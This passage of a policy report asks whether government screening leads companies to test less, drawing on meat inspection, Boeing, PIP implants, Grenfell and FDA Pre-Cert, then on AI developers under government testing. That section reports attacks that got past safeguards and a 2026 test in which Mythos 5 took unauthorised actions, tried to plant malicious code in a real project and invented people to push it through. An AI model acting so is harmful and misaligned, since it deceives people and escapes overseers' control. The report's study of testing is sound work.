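Other well-known failures of official approval are harder to classify, because screening can fail without causing companies to test less. In regulatory capture, the screeners come to serve the company they are supposed to check. In fraud, the company hides what it knows. Screeners may also lack the power to investigate properly or to stop a sale. For example, a developer might run its cyber tests, find a flaw and persuade a friendly official to ignore it. The flaw would still reach the public, but more testing by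 the company would not have prevented that.

### Meat plants that relied on their inspectors

Inspectors from the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, used to approve meat plants' blueprints and equipment, examine carcasses by sight, touch and smell, and check that each slaughterhouse was clean before work began in the morning. FSIS's *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996), the rule that replaced much of this system, describes companies that assumed they could sell their meat if the inspector found nothing wrong. In extreme cases, inspectors led "bucket brigades" of plant employees through the morning clean-up. FSIS said its own methods had encouraged plants to shift accountability for cleanliness to the inspector.

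The plants were also relying on a check that could not find the worst hazard, bacteria. Nobody can see or smell salmonella on a carcass, and FSIS estimated that bacteria on meat and poultry caused up to 5 million illnesses and 4,000 deaths a year.

FSIS did not measure how many plants relied on its inspectors in this way. Between 1993 and 1995 it made unannounced visits to 1,014 plants, and sanitation accounted for more than 60 per cent of the faults it found. Fewer than half of the plants accounted for 90 per cent of the sanitation faults. The cleaner plants often had their own written procedures and quality control, even though they were under the same inspection system. So inspection did not make every company careless, and some of the dirty plants might have been just as dirty without an inspector to rely on. FSIS also wanted to justify giving plants more of the work. But it had little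 reason to invent a story in which its own inspectors ended up organising the cleaning, so its account deserves some weight.

The agency kept its inspectors in the plants but changed what they inspected. Each plant had to write and follow its own cleaning procedures and draw up a plan identifying the hazards in its process and the points where it could control them. A plant that cooks hams, for example, might set a minimum temperature, record the temperature of each batch and decide in advance what to do with a batch that falls short. Inspectors would then check the records, watch the work and take samples. Slaughterhouses had to test carcasses for *E. coli*, a sign of faecal contamination, and meet a limit on salmonella. The largest plants had to have their plans working by January 1998 and the smallest by January 2000.

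The 1996 rule from the US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) required meat companies to do their own checks, and officials then mainly screened those checks. Opponents said that written cleaning procedures would only create paperwork. FSIS disagreed, and it could suspend inspection at a plant that persistently ignored its own procedures. The plant could not sell meat without inspection.

In the agency's tests, the share of raw chickens with salmonella fell in the first years of the new system, then rose from about 11 per cent in 2002 to about 16 per cent in 2005. In 2001 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case brought by the beef processor Supreme Beef, that the agency could not shut a plant just for failing the salmonella standard, because the bacteria might have arrived with the meat. A plant that tested and found a problem could therefore face a weaker penalty than the rule had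 threatened. This problem came from the agency's limited legal powers, not from government testing displacing the plants' own, though a weaker penalty also gives a plant less reason to look for salmonella.

### Giving plant staff the sorting work

In 1998 USDA began testing a bigger change at some chicken, turkey and hog slaughterhouses. On an ordinary chicken line, up to four government inspectors each examined as many as 35 birds a minute and told plant staff which to remove. In the pilot plants, company employees did this sorting. One inspector stayed at the end of each poultry line to look at the remaining birds, and others had more time to check hygiene elsewhere in the plant.

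The department thought the pilots had made food safer. According to Government Executive's *USDA* (2013), the official Alfred Almanza said inspectors found faecal material about half as often in pilot plants as in other plants, although they looked for it four times as often. The salmonella rate was 20 per cent lower. He expected extending the system to prevent at least 5,000 illnesses a year.

If the comparison is sound, companies could do the sorting at least as well as the government had. But GAO's *Food Safety* (2013), an audit for Congress, found serious weaknesses in the evidence. The department had compared 20 pilot chicken plants with 64 others over two periods of two years each, although the pilot had lasted more than a decade. It had not chosen the pilot plants at random. It never finished evaluating the five turkey plants, because there were so few, yet it proposed to extend the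 system to turkeys. It also estimated costs for 335 plants from 12 that had answered a survey in 2001, and did not disclose this limitation to the public.

It is hard to credit the sorting for the lower salmonella rate because pilot plants, unlike the other plants, also had to join a separate programme, announced in 2006, in which they tested for salmonella and showed the government that they had it under control. In return, chicken plants in the pilot could run their lines faster than the usual limit. The testing programme may have reduced contamination more than moving inspectors did. If so, the pilot is better evidence for requiring companies to test than for withdrawing official checks.

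GAO also asked 11 groups representing companies, workers, consumers and animal welfare about the pilots. The strengths they mentioned included giving plants responsibility for safety and freeing inspectors for more important work. The weaknesses included a lack of required training for the employees who took over the sorting.

USDA adopted an optional version of the system for poultry in 2014 and for hogs in 2019. The United Food and Commercial Workers union sued over faster hog lines, and in 2021 a federal judge in Minnesota struck down the part of the rule that had removed the speed limit. In February 2026 the department again proposed to let hog plants in the system set their own speed, as long as they kept "process control". It also proposed to let chicken plants in the system process 175 birds a minute instead of 140, and to raise the turkey limit from 55 to 60.

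FSIS's *Maximum Line Speed Under the New Swine Slaughter Inspection System* (2026) says a plant has process control when its food safety system is working as intended to control hazards consistently. Safe Food Coalition's *Comments on Proposed Rule* (2026), from consumer and labour groups, calls this standard vague. The standard also gives a plant a reason not to look for contamination, because a plant that finds more may have to slow down and lose money every day. FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) stresses that the inspector in charge of a poultry plant can order a slower speed if the plant loses process control or inspectors can't examine every bird properly. That safeguard depends on inspectors noticing the problem without much help from the plant.

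USDA supported its proposals with data showing that plants seldom broke the rules, according to The New Lede's *USDA seeks higher slaughterhouse line speeds*. The union answered that USDA was ignoring its own studies of worker injuries, one of which linked faster work with greater risk. This objection is important but doesn't bear on whether plants check their meat. A low count of violations is also hard to interpret when there are fewer people to find them. Truthout's *Trump’s Biggest Inaugural Donor Won Policy Changes That May Be Harming Workers* reports that the inspection service had lost many staff through buyouts and a hiring freeze, and that the official in charge of food safety had been a consultant to large meat companies. These ties make regulatory capture a reasonable worry, though they do not show that anyone changed a rule in return for a favour.

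### Boeing employees who acted for the regulator

Aircraft makers took on more of the official checks than meat plants did. American law lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorise an aircraft maker's employees to do much of the agency's certification work. When Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role, and a few dozen FAA staff oversaw them. The Boeing employees examined the company's designs and tests on the government's behalf, while Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions.

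The MAX had new software, known as MCAS, that pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing tested MCAS itself rather than leaving the testing to the FAA. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when the software came on unexpectedly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. The US House transportation committee, which investigated the crashes, reported in 2020 that several Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this result and did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the authorised employees who replied said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement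 with the Justice Department, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

The main problem was therefore how the findings were handled. The FAA had reduced its own checking because it relied on Boeing's, which is the opposite of displacement as this report defines it. Boeing's management also had influence over the people the FAA relied on.

There may have been some displacement too. American accident investigators found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots responded when the software pushed the nose down, but had not simulated the other cockpit alarms that a faulty sensor would set off. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond to such a failure quickly and correctly. Once the regulator has accepted an assumption, a company gains little in the approval process by testing it. But Boeing was also in a hurry to compete with Airbus, and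 might have skipped the more realistic test under any regulator.

Congress changed the rules for delegation in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf. It must also check a company's assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating approval of certain critical new features. The law also penalises managers who interfere with these employees. An expert panel set up under the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its group of these employees, which reduced but did not eliminate opportunities for retaliation.

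In 2019 the FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new MAX, and its own inspectors took over the job. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a MAX that Boeing had delivered about two months earlier. Investigators found that workers had not put back four bolts after a repair at the factory. The bolts belonged behind the cabin wall, where someone inspecting a finished plane could not have seen that they were missing. So the FAA's final inspections did not make up for poor checks on the assembly line.

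In September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again, every other week, saying this would free its inspectors to watch planes being built. It had renewed Boeing's wider authority for three years that spring. Like the meat agency, the FAA decided its inspectors would learn more from watching the company's process than from looking at finished products. It is too early to tell whether the FAA was right.

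### Eight announced visits to an implant maker

The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved kind. As European law allowed, PIP had chosen its own certifier, Germany's TÜV Rheinland, to assess its quality system. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice. It never looked at PIP's business records or had an implant examined. A French public authority discovered the industrial silicone in 2010.

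In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in the case of a German patient who had her implants removed in 2012 and claimed €40,000 from the certifier. Mrs Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that the manufacturer, PIP, was not using the approved silicone. A German appeal court had rejected her claim, partly because it considered regular announced visits sufficient unless something looked suspicious.

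The law allowed TÜV to visit unannounced, carry out or ask for tests during those visits, and demand any information it needed to justify the certificate. The European court held that TÜV had no general duty to do any of these things. But the court also held that a certifier has a "duty to be alert" and must take all necessary steps once there is evidence that a device may break the rules.

A certifier's duty to look harder is limited because it applies only after the certifier has seen evidence of a problem, and a certifier that never checks the account books will seldom see any. The manufacturer also chooses the certifier and can choose another next time. An AI auditor under a similar rule would be safest from lawsuits if it asked for few internal documents.

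*Defective medical devices* (Palmer and Campbell, 2017) points out that the court saw certifiers as working to protect patients, but that it left national courts to decide whether patients could sue them. Germany's highest civil court rejected Mrs Schmitt's claim later that year, but a Paris appeal court held TÜV liable to a large group of women in 2021.

PIP is mostly a case of fraud, and a French court convicted its founder in 2013. The company knew what it was putting in its implants, so it didn't need a certifier's visit or another test of its own to find out. But the certificate may have displaced checks by others. A surgeon who saw the European safety mark had little reason to send an implant to a laboratory, though a laboratory test might have exposed the fraud.

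European rules that have applied since May 2021 require certifiers to visit manufacturers at least once a year. At least once every five years, the certifier must also arrive unannounced and test product samples or have them tested. Unannounced visits would make PIP's fraud much harder to repeat, because a company can't prepare a good batch for a visit it doesn't expect. The sampling shouldn't lead manufacturers to test less, either, since it covers too few products to replace routine quality control.

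The EU had too few certifiers to reassess all the devices under the new rules in time, so in 2023 it extended the deadlines for many older ones to the end of 2027 or 2028. Governments that require independent evaluation of AI could face a similar shortage of evaluators.

### Certificates for the cladding on Grenfell Tower

The fire that killed 72 people at Grenfell Tower in London in 2017 spread through panels with a plastic core, which the manufacturer Arconic sold as Reynobond 55 PE. Arconic had marketed the panels in Britain since 2008 with a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a private body that certifies building products. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024), Arconic sent the certificate in April 2014 to Harley, the firm that would install the cladding, and Harley gave it to the main contractor, Rydon, and to the architects, Studio E.

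Arconic knew much more about the panels from its own tests than the certificate disclosed. Builders could rivet the panels flat to the wall or have them folded into boxes called cassettes. The cassettes failed a fire test disastrously in 2005 and failed again in 2011. In late 2013, according to Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower’s cladding system were tested*, the riveted panels were rated C and the cassettes E, although the certificate relied on an earlier B rating. Arconic told its sales teams in early 2014 to stop using the B rating. Its British sales manager sent out the certificate anyway, and cassettes were installed on the tower.

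The BBA could have found this out only by insisting on the test results. When it began work on the certificate in 2006, it agreed to write that the panels "may be regarded" as meeting the standard for tall buildings, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 28*, although Arconic had supplied no test that proved it. When the BBA reviewed the certificate in 2014, it asked for current data for 16 months, received none, and used information from Arconic's website, although it could have withdrawn the certificate for lack of evidence.

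The Grenfell Tower inquiry found that Arconic knew the certificate gave a misleading impression. Housing Today's *Arconic, Celotex and Kingspan slammed for ‘systematic dishonesty’ by inquiry report* reports that the inquiry called "systematic dishonesty" among manufacturers one very significant reason why the tower had combustible cladding. Arconic's subsidiary denies selling an unsafe product or misleading any certifier, according to Echo Live's *What has the Grenfell report concluded about Kingspan and the construction industry?*.

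The inquiry found that one of the insulation makers, Celotex, went further in 2014 by putting fire-resistant boards in critical places on a test wall to make sure that it passed. According to The Independent, the Building Research Establishment, which ran the test, was complicit, and the test report did not mention the boards. The government had owned the Establishment until 1997, and its name still carried authority.

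Arconic and Celotex ran tests and misused the results, so the Grenfell case does not show that a certificate led a manufacturer to test less. The displacement happened further down the supply chain, where people who might have questioned the panels relied on a certificate instead. The inquiry still held the architects largely responsible, because a competent designer should have recognised the danger. A clinic that buys an AI system with an official label may lack the skill to check it, and the label gives it a good excuse not to try.

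The government's first big change, in late 2018, was to ban combustible materials from the outer walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall. Designers of those walls no longer had to rely on certificates or decide whether a test result was good enough. The government then passed the Building Safety Act in 2022 and set up new regulators for tall buildings and construction products. It is hard to know whether certificates for products outside the ban have become more reliable.

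### Certifying software companies instead of products

In July 2017 the FDA started a pilot, known as Pre-Cert, that was similar to what some people want for AI developers. The FDA would judge whether a software company built and tested its medical products well and, if it did, review that company's individual products more lightly. The reason was that companies change software too often for the usual reviews to keep up. Nine organisations took part, including Apple, Samsung, Roche and the nonprofit Tidepool.

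FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022) explains that the pilot had nine companies because an American agency needs special approval to ask ten or more parties for the same information. Officials visited the companies, talked to their engineers and security staff, and looked at the measurements the companies used to run their own work. They collected 250 of these measurements and sorted them into nine categories, including defects, complaints, security, and tests of whether an update had broken something that used to work.

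The agency found this kind of data more revealing than the companies' written procedures. With it, the agency could tell a company that merely followed its process from one that changed its product when the numbers looked bad. A government that wanted to know whether its screening was displacing AI developers' own testing could ask for similar records, because a list of promised tests would not show whether developers had stopped acting on the results.

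The FDA then tried to use the appraisals in product reviews. It re-examined products it had already reviewed, and for new products it prepared mock applications to compare with the real ones. Reviewers could work with a short statement that a company had qualified or a full report on how the company worked, but a medium-length summary raised more questions than it answered. The first appraisals had also used no fixed criteria, so they were too vague to support a decision.

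Even a good appraisal of a company could not replace an examination of its product, because a company with excellent practices can still make something that doesn't work. The agency concluded that it would still need to check the clinical performance and cybersecurity of moderate-risk products, and that such checks were especially useful for new and high-risk ones. This is a warning for AI policy, since frontier models are almost by definition new and risky.

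The legal problems were just as serious. Only products going through one approval route could take part, and few did. Any special conditions the agency set for one of them would also have applied to similar products from companies outside the pilot. The agency also could not require extra information from the companies, which gave what they liked in forms that were hard to compare. In its 2022 report, the agency therefore asked for new legislation and ended the pilot. A lawyer interviewed for RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot* thought the agency also wanted more power to collect data on products after their release.

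The pilot did not establish whether precertified companies would have tested less. Every product still went through the normal review, so no company received the lighter treatment that might have tempted it to do so. The nine companies had also volunteered to let officials examine their work, so they were probably among the more confident ones.

### The successes that inquiries miss

Unlike most of these cases, Pre-Cert ended quietly. Governments mostly investigate screening programs after people have died, so their inquiries give a distorted picture of how screening affects companies.

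Suppose 1,000 products are approved. The makers of 200 test less because of the approval, and the makers of the other 800 test as much as before. If one in 100 products from the first group causes a disaster, and one in 400 from the second, each group will have two disasters. Someone who read the inquiry reports on all four disasters would conclude that approval leads half of makers to test less, when the true figure is one in five.

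Inquiries and case histories also contain little about the disasters that screening prevented. Frances Kelsey of the FDA is famous for holding up the approval of thalidomide in 1960, but only because thousands of children in other countries were born with severe injuries after their mothers took it. No one holds an inquiry into a flaw that a company found and fixed because it was worried about the inspector.

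Inquiries are good at showing how a particular failure happened, because investigators can read emails and question people under oath. A survey of cladding firms would not have revealed what Arconic's sales manager knew in April 2014. But inquiries can't show how common such behaviour is, and they rarely ask what the company would have done without any screening.

### What AI writers infer from other industries

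In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell ask whether approval regulation would suit frontier AI. Under this kind of regulation, a company must run a minimum set of experiments and then get a government licence based on them. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that a simple version would work, partly because the regulated product is hard to define, nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harms are, and many parties contribute to an AI system before it reaches its users.

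The Grenfell case supports them on the first and last of these points. One certificate covered both the riveted panels and the cassettes, although they burned very differently, and four companies handled the panels or the paperwork between Arconic's factory and the wall. An AI developer can likewise get approval for a model and then change it, or sell it to a company that changes it. The implants PIP made also differed from the design on file.

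But neither case is much of an argument against approval itself. Carpenter and Ezell's kind of approval requires the company to run experiments and show the regulator the results, whereas the BBA issued a certificate without seeing Arconic's worst tests. American regulators get more testing from stent makers by requiring trials. *Certified Safe* (2024), which cites Carpenter and Ezell, argues that approval rules for frontier AI deserve serious consideration but that some groundwork should come first. The meat rule and Pre-Cert suggest that part of this groundwork should be to give the agency the legal power to see a company's bad results and act on them.

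In *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), Merlin Stein and colleagues compare nine regimes in high-risk industries. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most safety-critical AI tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings, and that private auditors work under public oversight. Their reasons are the size of the risks, the sensitivity of the information and the high cost of verifying what AI companies claim. They think the public body in a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees.

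PIP and Grenfell fit this advice well, since in both cases the manufacturer was the customer of a private certifier that did not check carefully enough. The advice that evaluators need extensive access is sound but incomplete. TÜV had a legal right to PIP's records for ten years and never used it. Boeing's authorised employees had better access than any outsider could have, but some did not report what they saw.

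The meat inspectors are a harder case for Stein and colleagues. They worked for the government, owed nothing to the plants and were there every day. In 2013 USDA still had more than 3,700 inspectors and veterinarians at about 900 slaughterhouses, far more people than anyone proposes for AI. Yet meat inspection is the screening program with the clearest official account of displacement, and this may be partly because it was public and well staffed. A company can rely on an inspector who comes every morning and tells the staff what to clean, which it couldn't do with one who visits once a year.

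This doesn't mean that governments should hire fewer AI testers, but a government that builds a large testing team should decide early how to respond when a developer submits an obviously untested model. An official eager to help will start looking for the flaws herself. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) learned to have its inspectors ask for the plant's own records first.

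## What AI developers have done under government testing

AI developers keep records of their testing but publish very little of them. To find out whether government testing had changed a developer's own testing, an outsider would need figures for its testing staff, hours or budget from before and after officials began testing. The obvious cutoff is August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American testing agreements and NIST said its institute planned to suggest safety improvements to them. In September 2025 both companies described their work with the American and British institutes. Neither company gave such before-and-after figures, nor did the institutes in their own short statements.

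OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing, in three campaigns, of its safeguards against biological misuse. That is about two and a half years of work for one person. The figure combines work inside and outside the company, and there is no earlier figure to compare it with, so it can't show whether OpenAI's own testing increased or decreased.

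The rest of the evidence is indirect and consists of flaws that officials found, complaints about how long testing lasts, and reports that developers choose to publish.

### Flaws that officials found and companies fixed

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks for a user. CAISI had early access, which helped its staff learn how the system worked. They later attacked the released version and found two new security flaws. The flaws looked harmless until CAISI combined them with a way of misleading the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

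OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The speed is reassuring, but it also means that the finding had little consequence for OpenAI. The product was already on sale, so no launch was delayed, and OpenAI later published the episode as a success. In the illustrative model, a developer that expects flaws caught by the screen to have so little consequence tests less than it would without a screen. OpenAI's account does not show whether OpenAI tested less.

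British testers began work on OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. They sent the company more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI changed the product, how it enforced its rules and how it trained its filters, and the testers then tested the safeguards again. OpenAI also began testing its monitoring system against a set of the attacks that had worked.

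That last step is a small case of reinforcement, because attacks that officials discovered became part of OpenAI's own testing. The reinforcement was limited to the danger the officials were examining. If the engineers who built the new checks would otherwise have been testing for something else, the company's total testing may not have grown.

Similarly, Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that both institutes attacked several versions of the filters Anthropic uses to block dangerous requests, including the filters for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them. In one case it redesigned the safeguards, because the attack had exposed a whole class of weakness and a patch would have stopped only one example.

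Anthropic gave the officials its list of known vulnerabilities so that they could concentrate on promising targets. This should reduce the overlap between the two sets of tests, making the officials' tests more useful and harder for the company to treat as a replacement for its own. But as in the circuit-board experiment, the officials may have looked less carefully for vulnerabilities the list left out.

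There is little independent confirmation of the fixes. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with concrete security improvements but refers readers to the companies' own posts for details. The British AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* does the same, and adds that both companies gave the institute access to non-public tools and details of their safeguards. According to OpenAI, the British testers judged that its safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find an attack that worked on almost any forbidden question, and they set off many warnings while developing one.

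There is no good reason to doubt that officials found these flaws or that the companies fixed them. But the companies chose which examples to publish, and a company describing successful cooperation would be unlikely to mention a test it had dropped. Many flaws also remained after the fixes. In spring 2026, GAO's investigators needed under 12 hours of testing to get past the safeguards of each platform they tried, according to MeriTalk.

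### Reviews after the incidents of 2026

One British test in 2026 led to more testing by the developer, and the link is easy to trace. In July the institute gave AI agents a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It left them connected to the internet and switched off their developers' cyber safeguards. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that the agents took 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model tried to plant malicious code in a real software project and invented people to press for its approval. The project's maintainer rejected the code.

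Anthropic then investigated its own model, Mythos 5, by restarting it many times from one point in the original run, and did the same with three other models. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83 per cent of these replays and the other models in 0 to 13 per cent. Anthropic published these results on 23 October, the same day the institute published a fuller study. The institute found that the model kept attacking even when told that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

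Anthropic probably ran this analysis only because the British test went wrong, so this is a case of government testing reinforcing a developer's own. Similarly, American auditors put in more effort after inspectors faulted their work. But Anthropic ran the analysis after the model's release, and it covered only one kind of behaviour. Anthropic also said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour at once. If so, its engineers may have learned little about how the product behaves in ordinary use.

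The same incident reduced outside testing for a time. Ticong reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations while it tightened containment and monitoring. Anthropic was also dealing with three other incidents, disclosed on 30 July, in which its models had accessed real computer systems without permission. It planned an independent review with METR, which adds to the developer's own testing as defined here if Anthropic commissions it. But the embarrassment of the incidents is enough to explain the review, and Anthropic might have asked for it even without government testing.

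### Less time before release

The reports that look most like displacement are about OpenAI. In April 2025, eight months after the company signed the American agreement, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to assess new models, down from months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) reports that the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, and that OpenAI was also spending fewer resources on testing.

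When Obsolete, an online publication, asked OpenAI about the report, a spokesperson did not answer directly but pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework. The report is still hard to dismiss, because it had eight sources and they would have known how long their own tests took.

Competition is a likelier cause of the cuts than government testing. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) links them to a race for more powerful AI, and City AM names Google, Meta and xAI as the rivals. No one at OpenAI says in these accounts that government tests had made the company's own unnecessary. The cuts also affected outside groups, whose testing OpenAI would have wanted to keep if it were relying more on outsiders.

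Companies now release models more often, which may explain some of the fall in testing time before release. Six months on one model is about 26 weeks of testing, while a week on each of eight models a year is eight weeks, less than a third as much. But later tests can reuse questions and software from earlier ones, and several can run at once, so the amount of testing probably fell by less than the time before release did.

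If government testing had displaced OpenAI's own, OpenAI's tests for hacking and biological weapons should have shrunk more than the rest, because officials examined those dangers. Nobody has published a breakdown of the cuts by type of test. OpenAI's 5,000 hours on biological safeguards are evidence against displacement, since British testers were working on the same safeguards in 2025. But competition may have motivated the cuts, with official testing used as an excuse. To tell the motive from the excuse, a researcher would need to know what people said in the meetings where OpenAI set its launch dates.

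Outside evaluators made similar complaints in July 2026. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some said they now had days instead of weeks to test a model before its release. Researchers often share one connection to the model and reach its usage cap before they can finish a large test. Good tests have also become expensive. The head of one testing firm wanted to build a harder hacking test out of unpublished flaws in real software, which criminals and foreign governments also buy and which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

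Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that testing periods are short and access is limited because companies let evaluators in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he said. Brundage and colleagues likewise found that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

These complaints came two months after CAISI had extended its agreements to three more companies. The evaluators blamed speed, cost and their own weak position, and did not complain about CAISI, although government testers could have taken time that private ones used to have, since a company has a limited number of engineers to help both. Some of the evaluators, including Marius Hobbhahn of the testing organisation Apollo Research, shared METR's concern about dangers that arise before release. In the same month, OpenAI's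 models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test.

### What developers report about their own tests

Published reports allow comparisons over a longer period, although they omit any tests that companies don't disclose. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) collected 186 reports developers issued with new models and 248 sources published after release, mostly by outsiders. They scored each report on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental costs. A score of 0 meant no mention of the topic, 1 meant a vague mention, 2 meant results with little explanation, and 3 meant enough detail to understand the test.

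The developers' reports averaged 0.77 and the outside studies 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers collected the sources. They searched for outside studies topic by topic, so a study generally entered the sample because it addressed one of the topics, whereas a developer's report counted even if it covered none of the seven. The trend in developers' reports is more relevant here.

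| Models released in | Number of models | Bias | Environmental costs | All seven topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2022 | 4 | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.25 |
| July–September 2023 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| July–September 2024 | 22 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| July–September 2025 | 11 | 1.09 | 0.18 | 0.66 |

The average for all seven topics had dropped to 0.28 in spring 2025 before it recovered. Each quarter includes so few models that one careful or careless company can move the figures a good deal. But Reuel and colleagues also followed individual companies from one model to the next and found declines at Meta, Google and Anthropic.

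Government testing is a poor explanation for most of this. The largest fall in the table came before the autumn of 2023, while governments still had no testing teams. Officials in Britain and America have concentrated on weapons, hacking and safeguards, and no government test measures how much electricity a model uses. The researchers interviewed ten people from AI developers, who gave reasons other than government testing. One said that the company played down its work on bias because of the political climate. Another said that firms kept quiet about the environment because it had become a touchy subject. A developer could still have moved staff from bias to hacking because officials were looking at hacking.

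The first of these interviewees also said that companies run such evaluations only when they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." This is one anonymous person's view, but it offers some support for the idea that a legal duty to test leads companies to run tests they otherwise would not.

The study left out joint evaluations with UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research because they dealt with subjects such as biological weapons, so it does not cover the dangers that matter most here. But its scores for each model are public, so someone could compare OpenAI and Anthropic before and after August 2024 with Google and Meta, which had no agreement with the US government at the time. If effort had moved from social harms to the dangers officials check, reporting on social harms should have fallen further at OpenAI and Anthropic.

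System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, contain more information about weapons and hacking. Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 contains the clearest case of a company leaving tests for a danger to the government. Anthropic did not run its own tests for nuclear and radiological risks. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after America's nuclear weapons, evaluated the models and gave the company only general results.

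This may not be displacement, because Anthropic lacked the secret knowledge to do the tests properly. Without the agency, it might have run weaker tests based on public information. The agency's help also gave Anthropic a check that it now runs itself. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public private partnership* reports that the company now uses a filter developed with NNSA on conversations with Claude, and that early results are good. The same system card reports no specific tests for chemical weapons, on the grounds that biological ones were a higher priority, so a missing test does not necessarily mean that a company was relying on officials.

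Companies and governments have both tested models for hacking and biological dangers. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* describes the American and British institutes' joint tests of o1 before its release on 5 December 2024, and OpenAI's system card reports the company's own tests for both dangers. The card also reports tests of how persuasive the model was, which the joint tests didn't cover. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of severe dangers it tracks and said it would address the problem through its rules for using its products. OpenAI may have been shifting its effort towards the topics governments test, but it may also have simply judged persuasion less dangerous than pathogens.

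xAI makes a useful comparison because it had no American testing agreement until May 2026. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card for it only in August. The card covers biology, chemistry and hacking, so a company without an agreement was testing for much the same dangers, though it was slower to tell the public. None of these cards gives the hours or staff behind each test. If a company had reduced a month of attacks on its safeguards to a weekend, the heading in its card could have stayed the same.

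OpenAI's policy statements are no clearer. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government, rather than individual states, should "lead the testing and evaluation of the most advanced systems". OpenAI did not propose to do less testing itself, though the quotation reads that way out of context.

### Washington before London

In September 2026, the US government asked developers to let it test their models before British officials did. The table shows when UK AISI had access to some of the major models from this period.

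| Model | Release | UK AISI access before release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | Yes, jointly with the American institute |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | May and August 2025 | Yes, including their safeguards |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes, including its safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September 2026 | No, according to press reports |

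Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model to miss the institute's pre-release tests, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said this was because only a set of American organisations could use the model. That explains little, because the institute had tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British until American officials had tested them. The request affected the three models launched two days earlier (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior American official said that the government wanted to secure its own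 systems before partners saw the models, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model. The British had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request that AI developers not share models with Britain, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI. The reversal let companies share models with Britain again but did not require them to.

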